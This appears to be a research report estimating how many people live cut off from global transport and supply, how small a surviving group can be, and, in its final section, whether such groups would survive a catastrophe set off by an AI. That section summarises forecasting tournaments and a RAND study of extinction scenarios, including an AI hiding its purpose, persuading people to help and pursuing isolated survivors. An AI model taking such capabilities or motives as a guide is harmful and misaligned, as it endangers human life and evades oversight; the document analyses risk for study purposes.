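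There may also be unrecorded groups, and a researcher at Survival International told Live Science that this was likely. Doubling the number of isolated people would add 8,000 to the middle total for both tests, far less than the uncertainty about closed valleys. Published estimates of North Sentinel's population differ by even less. Discover's *5 of the Most Isolated Peoples on Earth* gives 50 to 200 people, while the usual estimate is 50 to 150.

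For people at sea, the uncertainty is in the number of vessels. Faunalytics' *Most Fishing Vessels Operate Hidden From Public Knowledge* summarises a satellite study that found about 63,300 vessels operating at any moment, about half of them fishing. Three quarters of the fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. The 5,000 distant-water vessels in the middle column would be about a sixth of the study's fishing vessels. Tracking data could be enough to count merchant crews, but it would miss much of the fishing fleet, which matters more.

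The opposite mistake is to count places that look remote on a map but receive traffic every week. If visitors come at random and on average once a week, the chance that a place has gone more than 30 days without one is e^(−30/7), or about 1.4 percent. With a regular weekly flight, it is zero. If all two million people of the Sahara whom forecasters mentioned in a tournament on existential risk lived in places with random weekly visits, about 28,000 of them would be in a place that had gone more than 30 days without a visitor.

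Finally, people may end their own isolation. In an emergency, most sailors would try to go home, even against their captain's advice. If every crew and station in the middle column did so in the first weeks, the count would fall from 116,000 to 43,000, close to the number who would remain after a year without deliveries. Islanders might also let relatives come back from abroad.

Forest peoples are less predictable. Walker, Kesler and Hill wrote that everyone they interviewed after contact said they had stayed apart for fear of being killed or enslaved, and had wanted to trade, above all for steel. If gunmen and loggers stopped coming, some groups might look for axes in villages where people had died of the disease. The Txapanawa, a group of about 40, came out of the forest in June 2014 after fleeing massacres in Peru, so violence can also drive people out. But Wamaxuá Awá, who came into contact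 in 2009, told Survival International that any Awá still in the forest should stay there.

### Whether the number is falling

Roads and mines are reducing the number of isolated people, and air services shorten the gaps between visits to islands and highland villages. According to Survival International, logging directly threatens nearly 65 percent of isolated groups, mining more than 40 percent and government-sponsored infrastructure at least 38 groups. The nearest illegal gold mine is 15 km from the isolated Yanomami, and miners have reportedly killed some of them. Survival International warns that more than 90 groups could be gone within ten years. If those groups were of average size, losing them would cut the number of isolated people who pass both tests from 8,000 to about 4,000.

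That forecast comes from a campaign and assumes that current activity continues unchecked. The Acre population is growing, but growth of 4 percent a year would add only about 360 people in a decade to a group of 750, too few to offset such losses.

Researchers disagree about what happens to isolated people after contact. Survival International states that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. Walker, Kesler and Hill noted that deaths from such epidemics have fallen over the past century, and argued for planned contact with small groups that are not growing, provided that doctors stay for a long time. They also found that Brazilian peoples were on average over five times larger earlier in the twentieth century than when sustained contact began, so much of the loss came during the years of raids and brief encounters, while the groups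 still counted as isolated. A group that survives contact and keeps its gardens leaves the travel count but can stay in the supply count.

An air service can remove a whole community from the travel count. The service does not by itself stop its members from feeding themselves, though it makes imported food easier to buy.

Satellite internet carries no people or goods, so it does not directly change physical isolation. Indirectly, it can help protect isolated peoples or endanger them. Survival International reports that Indigenous organisations use the growing number of connections in and around their villages to publicise invasions of isolated peoples' land, but it also lists influencers among the dangers to these peoples. In 2025 the authorities arrested a would-be influencer who had landed briefly on North Sentinel Island without meeting any of the islanders.

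By contrast, more sailors are probably out of port for over 30 days than a decade ago, because the merchant fleet has grown since 2021 and the average haul has lengthened. The number of people cut off for a month may therefore rise while the number who could stay cut off falls.

### What the published lists assumed

Much of the disagreement between published figures arises because they use different definitions without stating them. Most writers on refuges have concentrated on distance, which is the travel test. Baum and Adams observe that earlier research favoured very remote places because separation reduces exposure to the hazard and keeps desperate outsiders away. Turchin and Green's figure of 1,000 submariners also falls under the travel test, and it is close to this report's middle value for submarines past 30 days.

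Beckstead's list mixes groups that meet different definitions. Submarine crews pass only the travel test, and only for part of the year. Isolated peoples pass both tests. Bunkers are nearly empty on an ordinary day, so they add almost no one under either test. Murphy's "few hundred or thousand" survivors are closest to 3,000, the low total for people who pass both tests, but they include people on submarines and in bunkers.

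Rodriguez's minimum of 50 million is a count of people who can feed themselves, whether or not outsiders visit them. *Islands as refuges*, in which Turchin and Green marked Japan as self-sustaining, mostly uses the same definition. Boyd and Wilson applied the supply test to whole nations and only to food, so 26 million Australians can pass it.

UN DESA's *Indigenous Day celebrates ‘guardians of the environment’* gives a figure of about 200 isolated groups but no number of people. The figure is close to Survival International's 196, but its wording also includes groups in initial contact, so the two are not directly comparable. The tournament's figure of ten thousand uncontacted people matches the middle value here for isolated peoples, most of whom pass both tests, while its two million Saharans live in a harsh place that outsiders can reach.

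## From a head count to the chance that someone survives

The middle estimate was that 36,000 people are cut off, independent and able to last a generation. Whether any of them would outlive a catastrophe can depend more on how many separate communities they form than on how many people there are. It also depends on how likely each community is to die out and whether one event could destroy them all.

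### Many groups or many people

Suppose the survivors of a catastrophe live in n groups, and each group dies out with probability q, whatever happens to the others. Humanity goes extinct only if every group fails, so

P(extinction) = qⁿ

Rodriguez worked this out for a catastrophe that leaves 8 million people alive, using a very pessimistic q of 99 percent.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
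|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

In groups of 1,000 or fewer, the same 8 million people would be almost certain to leave survivors somewhere.

The comparison is biased against large groups, because a city of a million should be harder to wipe out than a town of 10,000. If q is 99 percent for a group of 10,000, the chance that ten such groups all die out is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A single group of 100,000 with a q of 90 percent therefore gives about the same chance that someone survives. For a worse catastrophe with 800,000 survivors, Rodriguez put q at no more than 90 percent for a group of 10,000 and 80 percent for a group of 100,000. At those limits, the chance that everyone dies out is about 1 in 5,000 if the survivors are in eighty groups of 10,000, and just under 17 percent if they are in eight groups of 100,000.

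Splitting a group in two helps if each half's chance of dying out, q, is below the square root of the whole group's. If a town has an 81 percent chance of dying out, for example, splitting it helps as long as each half has less than a 90 percent chance. Splitting a village of 40 probably wouldn't help, because both halves might have too few young couples.

The dispute over whether the Amazon has 187 isolated groups or only 30 to 50 societies therefore matters more here than in the head count. If q is 95 percent and the groups are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 15,000 for 187 groups and 21 percent for 30.

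### When groups fail together

Real groups share some dangers. Let c be the probability of a common cause, a single event or process that destroys every group together. The groups face their separate risks only in the remaining cases, so

P(extinction) = c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

With q at 95 percent, the results are as follows.

| Number of groups | No common cause | 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
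| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 50 | 8% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 5% |

Adding groups never brings the last column below 5 percent. Once there are about 58 groups, the common cause accounts for more than half of the risk, and finding a few dozen more hamlets changes little.

A disaster can also destroy every group in one region and spare the others. If there are r regions with m groups in each, and each region independently suffers such a disaster with probability s, then

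P(extinction) = [s + (1 − s)·qᵐ]ʳ

With 200 groups, q at 95 percent and s at 50 percent, the chance of extinction is 2 percent if the groups live in ten regions of 20, and 25 percent if they live in two regions of 100. Isolated peoples are closer to the second arrangement, because most of the known groups live in the Amazon. Most of the eight groups that Walker and colleagues tracked by satellite up to 2014 lived in two clusters near the Peru-Brazil border.

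Uncertainty about q also makes the groups' outcomes correlated. Suppose q is the same for all 200 groups and is equally likely to be 90 percent or 99.9 percent. The chance that every group dies out is close to zero if q is 90 percent and 82 percent if q is 99.9 percent, so the overall chance is 41 percent. Putting the average q, just under 95 percent, into the formula instead makes extinction seem almost impossible. Using a single best guess for q can therefore greatly understate the risk of extinction.

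Rodriguez warned that the simple calculation understates the risk whenever groups share dangers. For example, a nuclear winter would cool every region, though less in the Southern Hemisphere (5 to 10 degrees Celsius in models) than in the Northern (10 to 30). Shock and distrust might make cooperation harder for survivors everywhere. If only part of Australia remained habitable, one drought or weapon could kill everybody.

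Other conditions would make the groups' fates less correlated. Long-distance travel would mostly stop, so an epidemic in one place would be less likely to reach the next. Some groups would consist mainly of farmers and others of lawyers, and a few would happen to include many people resistant to a particular disease.

Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, argued in a comment on the post that the danger comes mainly from future wars with far larger arsenals, such as billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Such pursuit would be a common cause of death across groups, because their distance from each other would not protect them if someone were searching for them all.

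Past disasters provide evidence about regional shocks but very little about c. In 1931, their deadliest year in the past century, natural disasters killed more than 3.5 million people, or just under 0.2 percent of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent. Setting c at 5 percent rather than 0.05 percent is therefore mostly a judgement about future weapons and technologies.

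### How small a group can be

A minimum viable population is only meaningful with a stated risk and time period. The conservation biologist Mark Shaffer introduced the concept in 1981 and defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Ecologists now more often use a 95 percent chance over 50 to 100 years. Rodriguez put the minimum for humans at 100 to 1,000 people, with a sufficient balance of the sexes, but did not specify a risk or time period.

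A reply in the comments traced the range to Hanson, whose figure of 100 survivors rested on two genetic studies of how people colonised new lands. Hey (2005) estimated in *On the Number of New World Founders* that the founding population of the Americas had an effective size of fewer than 80. Effective size is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal numbers of breeding men and women, that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. It is usually well below the head count, which includes children, old people and adults who never have children. If the effective size was a third of the head count, Hey's estimate would allow for nearly 240 founders, so it doesn't show that 80 people are enough.

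The same distinction applies to the conservation rule of thumb that a population needs 50 individuals to avoid inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Both numbers are effective sizes, as *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* makes clear, so they correspond to 150 and 1,500 people if effective size is one third of the head count. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters, reviews a dispute over whether to double both numbers. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook say that newer evidence requires it, while Jamieson and Allendorf consider the old rule sufficient.

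A small group can also die out through bad luck. If most of its babies in one decade are boys, it may have too few mothers in the next generation. *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations* (White, 2017) simulated this by following each person week by week through marriage, births and death. The simulation raised death rates when the population exceeded a set size and lowered them when it fell short, so the group stayed roughly stable. About 150 people were usually enough to last 400 years. Looser marriage rules reduced the number, because more women had partners during their fertile years.

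White found no support for an older figure of about 500, which came partly from the average size of Aboriginal Australian language groups, many of which had fewer than 200 members. But White's simulation covered only ordinary chance in births, deaths and sex ratio, and left out the distance between bands, so 150 is a minimum for fairly quiet times. An earlier simulation by Moore, which White reviewed, started with groups of 4 to 60 people. At low fertility they always died out. At high fertility, even groups of ten often grew quickly if they survived the first dangerous years. A modern population also needs more births than the usual replacement rate suggests. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation that, allowing for chance, women need to have 2.7 children on average, and that a surplus of girls lowers the risk of extinction.

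Researchers who plan voyages to other stars have reached very different answers to the same question. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) gives 98 settlers, Moore 150 to 180, and Smith 14,000 to 44,000. The 98 settlers follow breeding rules that limit inbreeding, which survivors of a catastrophe are unlikely to do. Smith wanted to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible, which takes far more people. According to *World ships* (2020), Moore's travellers were meant to return to Earth and marry into a large population.

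Actual founding populations give a sense of scale. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* uses models fitted to archaeological evidence to estimate that 517 people settled New Zealand in about 1244. The population grew by around 1 percent a year, to roughly 120,000 in 1769. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* cites a minimum of about 1,300 founders for Sahul, the landmass that once joined Australia and New Guinea. Neither figure is the minimum that founding populations need in general. The New Zealand estimate best fits what happened there, and fewer settlers might also have succeeded.

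The closest evidence on small survivor groups comes from Brazil. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied censuses of 238 Indigenous societies that had come into contact with outsiders. Among the 128 societies whose lowest recorded population around or after contact could be identified, the median low was 108 people, and three groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. About 85 percent of the surviving populations grew over the period on record.

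Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the minimum viable population there is on the order of 100. Their data don't quite establish that, because the censuses cover only societies that survived, and about three quarters of the region's known societies had died out. Some of the growth also came from immigration and mergers with other groups, which might not be possible for the last people on Earth. In the researchers' simulations, the average chance of extinction within a century fell from 98 percent for two people to about zero for more than 500.

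Those simulations left out inbreeding, which probably matters most for the smallest groups. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why Neanderthals died out, included it, using the harm measured in modern humans. With only inbreeding and chance, starting populations of 100 or more survived in virtually all scenarios, and only those of 50 were at risk. But the study concluded that inbreeding, chance and Allee effects, such as the difficulty of finding a mate when people are few, might together be enough to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Inbreeding need not prevent recovery. As Rodriguez noted, 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several genetic diseases.

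Conservation biologists have had a similar argument over whether every species needs at least 5,000 adults. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, reanalysed the data behind that number and found plausible values from 425 to 54,712, depending on the species. They also stressed that a population's size matters little when it is shrinking fast. A group of 100 people seems to have an uncertain chance of surviving for a century, and a group of 500 seems reasonably safe, if they have food and are not under attack. To survive many centuries of famines and epidemics, a group might need several thousand people, or neighbours to intermarry with.

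### Ships' crews and scattered bands

Few crews could found a population. With Nm breeding men and Nf breeding women, the effective size is

Ne = 4·Nm·Nf / (Nm + Nf)

A submarine with 150 men and five women has an effective size of about 19, and a trawler with 25 men has an effective size of zero. About 72,000 of the 116,000 people in the middle 30-day estimate are on ships or submarines, so most of the people cut off on a given day add almost nothing to n. They could still help if they reached a community ashore, though they might bring disease.

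Small bands on land face a similar problem unless they find one another. Rodriguez estimated how far apart groups of survivors would be if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land. In groups of ten, each would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire, and the next group would be roughly 40 km away. In groups of 100, each would have an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area, and the nearest neighbours would be about 140 km away. If only 8,000 people survived, in 80 groups of 100, the distance would be around 1,400 km.

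These distances are optimistic because they ignore seas and mountains, but survivors would not wander at random either. Rodriguez expected them to meet at rivers, roads and the cities where they went to scavenge, and to signal with fires or repaired radios. Rodriguez also thought they could drive, assuming that petrol would last five years, although one commenter noted that it goes bad within three to six months. With 800,000 survivors, Rodriguez thought it extremely likely that some groups would end up well above the minimum.

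Bands might instead avoid each other for fear of disease or violence. Rodriguez doubted that thousands of groups would do so for a whole generation, because larger communities have so many advantages. Isolated peoples are a partial counterexample, since some have avoided outsiders for over a century. This suggests that well-founded fear can outlast a generation.

### Where extinction becomes likely

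Rodriguez judged how likely each of three catastrophes was to cause extinction within about a generation. In the mildest, half of humanity dies, but roads, power plants and farms remain intact. Rodriguez thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely in that case. Shulman thought that even a collapse of industry was implausible, since the survivors could keep using the best half of the farmland and oil wells. Another commenter replied that industry might fail because workers stayed at home during such a deadly pandemic.

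The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90 percent of people, destroys much of the infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. Rodriguez expected famine and fighting to reduce the remaining 800 million to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions, and considered extinction very unlikely. Farming would probably still be possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and the cooling would last ten years at most. One study estimated that fallout from a war with 10,000 megatons of weapons would make about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults, and the American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that megatonnage.

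In the third, a war with nuclear and biological weapons leaves only 800,000 people. The remaining food would be enough to feed so few people for decades, but most of it would spoil first. Rodriguez expected them to live on it for about a decade or longer while they learned to farm and fish. Droughts, storms and epidemics would probably cut their number to tens of thousands. Rodriguez still called extinction fairly unlikely. One sentence in the post says "fairly likely", but Shulman flagged this as a slip.

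Rodriguez's best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. The post does not derive this range. If survivors live in groups of 1,000, the formula gives even odds of extinction when q is about 99 percent for 80 groups, or 92 percent for eight. These values are pessimistic for groups of 1,000, especially since most of the surviving Brazilian societies recovered from much smaller numbers. However, most of Rodriguez's survivors would never have grown their own food.

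### Whether cut-off people would do better than other survivors

The 36,000 people in the middle estimate fall inside Rodriguez's range, so if they were ordinary survivors, extinction would be about as likely as not. But they are better placed than ordinary survivors in several ways. They already feed themselves, so they wouldn't need a stock of leftover food while they learned to farm. They live in communities with children, have the local knowledge that the Franklin expedition lacked, and would be far from the fighting over shops and warehouses.

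Distance and hostility to strangers can also keep disease away, and Walker and colleagues suggested that isolation has probably helped the people of North Sentinel in this way. *Islands as refuges* notes that quarantine spared American Samoa and New Caledonia any deaths from the 1918 influenza, but both had warning of the disease and a government that could enforce a quarantine.

There is evidence from the Amazon that an isolated people can grow without outside help. The group in Acre lived in several clusters of longhouses in 2000 and has since spread in three directions, with part of it splitting off to the south in 2016. If one cluster loses many people, the others may be able to supply marriage partners, which ecologists call a rescue effect. A catastrophe might also remove the loggers and miners who threaten such groups.

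But most isolated groups are too small to rely on growth. In 2016, Walker and colleagues classed every group they studied, except the large one in Acre, as critically endangered. Three were single villages with no links to related ones. A small group on the edge of its people's former range is also more likely to lose skills, because it has fewer people to remember them and nobody nearby to relearn them from. These groups were struggling before any catastrophe, though much of the pressure on them came from outsiders.

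Disease is the other weakness. People who live through a pandemic in a city may be immune or naturally resistant. A forest group that the pandemic missed has no such protection, and it may also lack resistance to influenza and measles, so the first survivors to visit could bring infections that kill most of its members. Among 24 Brazilian societies with good records, the population fell by an average of 43 percent after contact. Where Hamilton and colleagues had records of the crash, three out of four showed a decline of more than 80 percent. A group of 44, the median size of the smaller isolated groups, would have about 25 people left after an average decline and nine after an 80 percent one. If the pathogen persisted in animals or in carriers, every unexposed group would face this danger, so their chances of survival would not be fully independent.

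Whether cut-off people would do better therefore depends on how long they would have to survive alone. They would have a clear advantage over other survivors in the first years after a pandemic that died out quickly. Over several generations, a group's size and its links to neighbours probably matter more than its isolation, and a few large groups may be worth more than many small ones. If thirty small groups each have an independent 95 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 21 percent. For three large groups with a 30 percent chance each, it is just under 3 percent. The Mashco Piro, the Hongana Manyawa and the isolated people of Acre probably each number 500 or more, though the Mashco Piro live in separate bands, and nobody knows how often the bands intermarry.

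## One attack by an AI: would the unreached groups survive it

If an AI system set off a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and did not run the world afterwards, the people out of reach at the time would face much the same hazards as if a government had caused it. But an AI might choose a catastrophe that reaches further, or make sure that it had missed nobody. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued about both possibilities, and a RAND Corporation team examined them in 2025.

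### A tournament that counted 5,000 people as extinct

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 were experts. Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers in a post on the AI results, but the post's table covers 88 superforecasters, so Williams is probably right.

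Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and argued in teams. Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for many decades, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. A disease whose only survivors were 4,000 people in healthy villages would therefore count as extinction. The medians for AI were as follows.

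| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People who are cut off can affect only whether a catastrophe becomes extinction. Dividing forecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by their median probability of an AI catastrophe, both for 2100, puts the chance of that step at 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts. These figures are approximate because a ratio of medians may differ from the typical person's ratio. For superforecasters, the same division gives about 2 percent for nuclear war and just over 1 percent for engineered pathogens. The same forest peoples and remote villages exist in all three cases, so superforecasters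 seem to have thought that AI could reach isolated people in ways that a war or an epidemic could not. The mechanisms that teams discussed included technologies that do not exist yet.

The 20 percent of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers were less worried. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, about a twentieth of the chance they gave for catastrophe.

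Some of the superforecasters' confidence came from doubt that powerful AI would arrive this century. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. Under that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent; the same group had put AI extinction at 0.225 percent in the tournament. The experts' estimate rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the new question gave no threshold for extinction and did not require AI to be the cause.

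Events have since weakened that doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had already resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability and experts 8.6 percent. This result is only weak evidence about whether remote people would survive. Accuracy on the resolved questions also did not correlate with participants' views on long-run risk.

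The experts' figures also have problems. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with these risks, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording had affected tournament participants less, since most experts had already formed views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion had barely changed either group's forecasts.

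Newer forecasts mostly concern catastrophe rather than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert sees a 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. The published highlights give no figure for extinction. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the 2022 experts' medians imply, the chance of extinction under rapid progress would be 2.5 percent, but that fraction is itself a guess from four years earlier.

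Individual researchers have given higher numbers. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent and regards such estimates as guesses. Neither researcher's figure includes an explanation of what would happen to people in the forest or at sea, so it can't easily be corrected by counting them.

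### Ten thousand forest dwellers and two million Saharans

Tournament teams discussed those people. One of the main arguments against extinction in Hadshar's summary is that millions of people live very remotely, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. One team estimated that there are about ten thousand uncontacted people and two million inhabitants of the Sahara, and noted that 5,000 is small by comparison. Another thought that even an AI trying to turn the planet into raw material would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village. A third compared remote people to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

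The figure of ten thousand agrees with the middle estimate for isolated peoples, but it leaves only a small margin above the tournament's threshold of 5,000. If four in ten of the roughly 8,000 people who have gone 30 days without contact died of other causes in the following years, fewer than 5,000 would remain.

One team went further and argued that humanity could survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single uncontacted tribe fully isolated itself. That may be true, but that outcome would still have been extinction under the tournament's definition, because even the largest known isolated people has fewer than 1,000 members.

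The two million Saharans are a different case, because people in a harsh place can still have regular visitors. If visits were random and averaged one a week, the numbers of people who had gone without a visit would be as follows.

| Days since last visitor | Saharans cut off for longer |
|---|---|
| 14 | 270,000 |
| 30 | 28,000 |
| 90 | About 5 |

Many Saharans might cope better if supplies stopped, since herders and oasis farmers produce some of their own food. But desert towns depend on grain and fuel from elsewhere, and nobody seems to have counted how many people could manage without them.

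In the debate, the teams used "remote" in two senses, hard to attack and isolated from other people. One team mentioned farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, whom an attacker would have to hunt down one valley at a time. But a contagious disease would reach them without further effort by the attacker, because they walk to market. The claim that millions live beyond an AI's reach is therefore plausible for weapons that have to be aimed, but only tens of thousands live beyond the reach of a disease that spreads silently for a month.

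### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, set a stricter standard than the tournament by counting only the death of every human. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate. People living beyond global transport and supply networks would fare very differently in each.

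| Scenario | RAND's finding | What would reach people who are cut off | Count that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Cold, and fallout in some regions | Independent of supply: about 100 million |
| Engineered pandemic | Extinction possible; likelihood unknown | Nothing, until a person or animal brings the disease | Cut off, independent and able to last a generation: about 36,000 |
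| Extreme warming | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Heat, everywhere | None |

In the nuclear case, the team supposed that an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to hit them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Enough people would survive elsewhere that the isolated peoples would add little to humanity's chances of survival.

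By contrast, isolation would not protect forest peoples in the Amazon from extreme warming. The team considered industrial gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. In enough quantity, they could leave no habitable place on Earth. Under ordinary climate change, Vermeer expects people to move, to the poles if necessary. The Amazon's forest peoples could not, and they would probably meet deadly heat long before anyone in Greenland. The obstacles for an AI would be producing the gases on a huge scale and hiding both its purpose and the effects.

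That leaves the pandemic as the case in which people who are cut off matter most. Vermeer's team thought that lethality of nearly 100 percent was probably achievable, and that the main limit was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, likewise states that after releasing a disease, the AI would have to take "follow-up actions to reach isolated groups" and kill the survivors.

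RAND's isolated groups are mostly people who would react to a warning. If the disease had spread everywhere before anyone noticed, only the 36,000 people who were already out of reach would escape it.

How much they add depends on how deadly the disease is. Suppose that it infects everyone else, some 8 billion people.

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors among the infected | Unreached people as a share of all survivors |
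|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 million | 0.4% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 4% |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 31% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 82% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The unreached would outnumber the other survivors only if the disease spared fewer than about five people in a million. If it spared more, most of the people who could rebuild humanity would be ordinary survivors, though they would be scattered and not used to growing food. Even a disease that reached every person on Earth would have to kill all but about six in ten million to bring the population below 5,000, which may be why superforecasters rated extinction from engineered pathogens as so much less likely than catastrophe.

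### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting survivors after a single attack depends on four conditions: (1) some groups are out of reach on the day, (2) the attack misses at least one of them, (3) nobody then pursues that group, and (4) the group lasts for generations on its own. Murphy's post about bunkers and submarines relied on all four in discussing pandemics, and the tournament teams relied mainly on the third.

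**Some groups are out of reach.** This is the safest premise if the catastrophe happened today, since even the lowest estimate is 1,500 people. But the tournament asked about extinction by 2100. If isolated groups disappear as fast as Survival International fears, an argument that relies on the forest peoples will be much weaker in 2060 than it is now.

**The attack misses at least one group.** Against a disease, this depends first on how long it spreads before anyone notices.

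A more serious objection is that the disease could persist in animals or the environment, so that a lack of recent contact would protect people only at first. Suppose that 30 groups escape initially, and that each year the disease has a 5 percent chance of reaching any given group. Each group would then have about an 8 percent chance of staying untouched for 50 years, and the chance that at least one did so would be 91 percent. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, the chance that at least one group stayed untouched would fall to 14 percent. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic for a hypothetical disease. The calculation treats the groups as independent, which overstates the chance that any survive if birds or monkeys carry the disease through a whole forest. It also assumes that a group dies out as soon as the disease arrives, which may understate that chance, because some people might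 resist the disease or it might have become milder.

The other objection is that an attacker could target these groups deliberately. Beckstead thought reaching isolated peoples would take a special effort. An accidental release or an attack aimed at cities would not include that effort, but an attacker that wanted extinction would have a reason to make it. RAND's team also noted that such an attacker might combine several methods, so that people who escaped one would face another.

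The teams' argument that an AI would have no motive to pursue survivors is strongest if the AI attacks for a limited purpose, such as stopping people from switching it off. Villagers without electricity couldn't switch it off, so killing the last few thousand people would take effort and gain the AI nothing.

But RAND's team concluded that extinction would be implausible in all three of its scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". If that is right, the attacks that could cause extinction are those by actors who seek it, and they would have a motive to reach remote villages. The argument from motive is therefore a good reason to think that an AI would rarely attempt extinction, but not that people would survive an attempt. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability of extinction because an AI seems unlikely to seek it should not lower it again on the grounds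 that nobody would bother with remote villages.

There is also an argument from ability, which doesn't depend on what the AI wants. RAND's team identified four capabilities that an AI would need:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

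The last capability is the hardest to combine with a pandemic. The infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the report. An AI that killed the people who kept its power running might then be unable to search for survivors in the Amazon. For present systems, this makes a single attack much more survivable than a war in which one side's soldiers are still alive to search. The obstacle would matter less if robots could maintain power plants and data centres, and it would not limit what the AI did before the collapse. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to. Some critiques of the study, such as the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, assume an AI that stays in control and so has no deadline,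 rather than a single attack.

An AI could also conceivably cause human extinction without intending to or pursuing survivors. Hadshar lists arguments from teams that an AI might change the environment for its own purposes, for example by cooling the planet, and make it uninhabitable as a side effect. RAND's team found no unintentional route to extinction in the scenarios it studied. The teams Hadshar cites imagined an AI with far greater powers over the planet than the RAND scenarios required, and the disagreement is over whether such powers are possible.

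A few hundred people with food and neighbours have a fair chance of surviving a century, but an attack could make that century harder than usual. According to RAND's report, a smaller humanity without a functioning society would be less resilient to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could remain a high risk even if a viable population survived at first. This applies less to isolated peoples, who never relied on that society, though other survivors could still bring them the disease.

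To see how the premises combine, let m be the chance that the attack misses at least one viable group, u the chance that nobody pursues those it missed, and k the chance that at least one of them then lasts. If groups certainly exist,

P(someone survives among the unreached) = m · u · k

If m is 95 percent, and k and the chance of no pursuit are each 90 percent, the chance of survival is 77 percent. If a new survey found twice as many isolated groups, m might rise to 98 percent and k to 94 percent, which would raise the chance of survival to 83 percent. If instead the number of groups stayed the same and the chance of pursuit rose from 10 to 80 percent, the chance of survival would fall to 17 percent. These inputs are only illustrations, but with any plausible set, the result depends far more on the attacker than on the number of groups.

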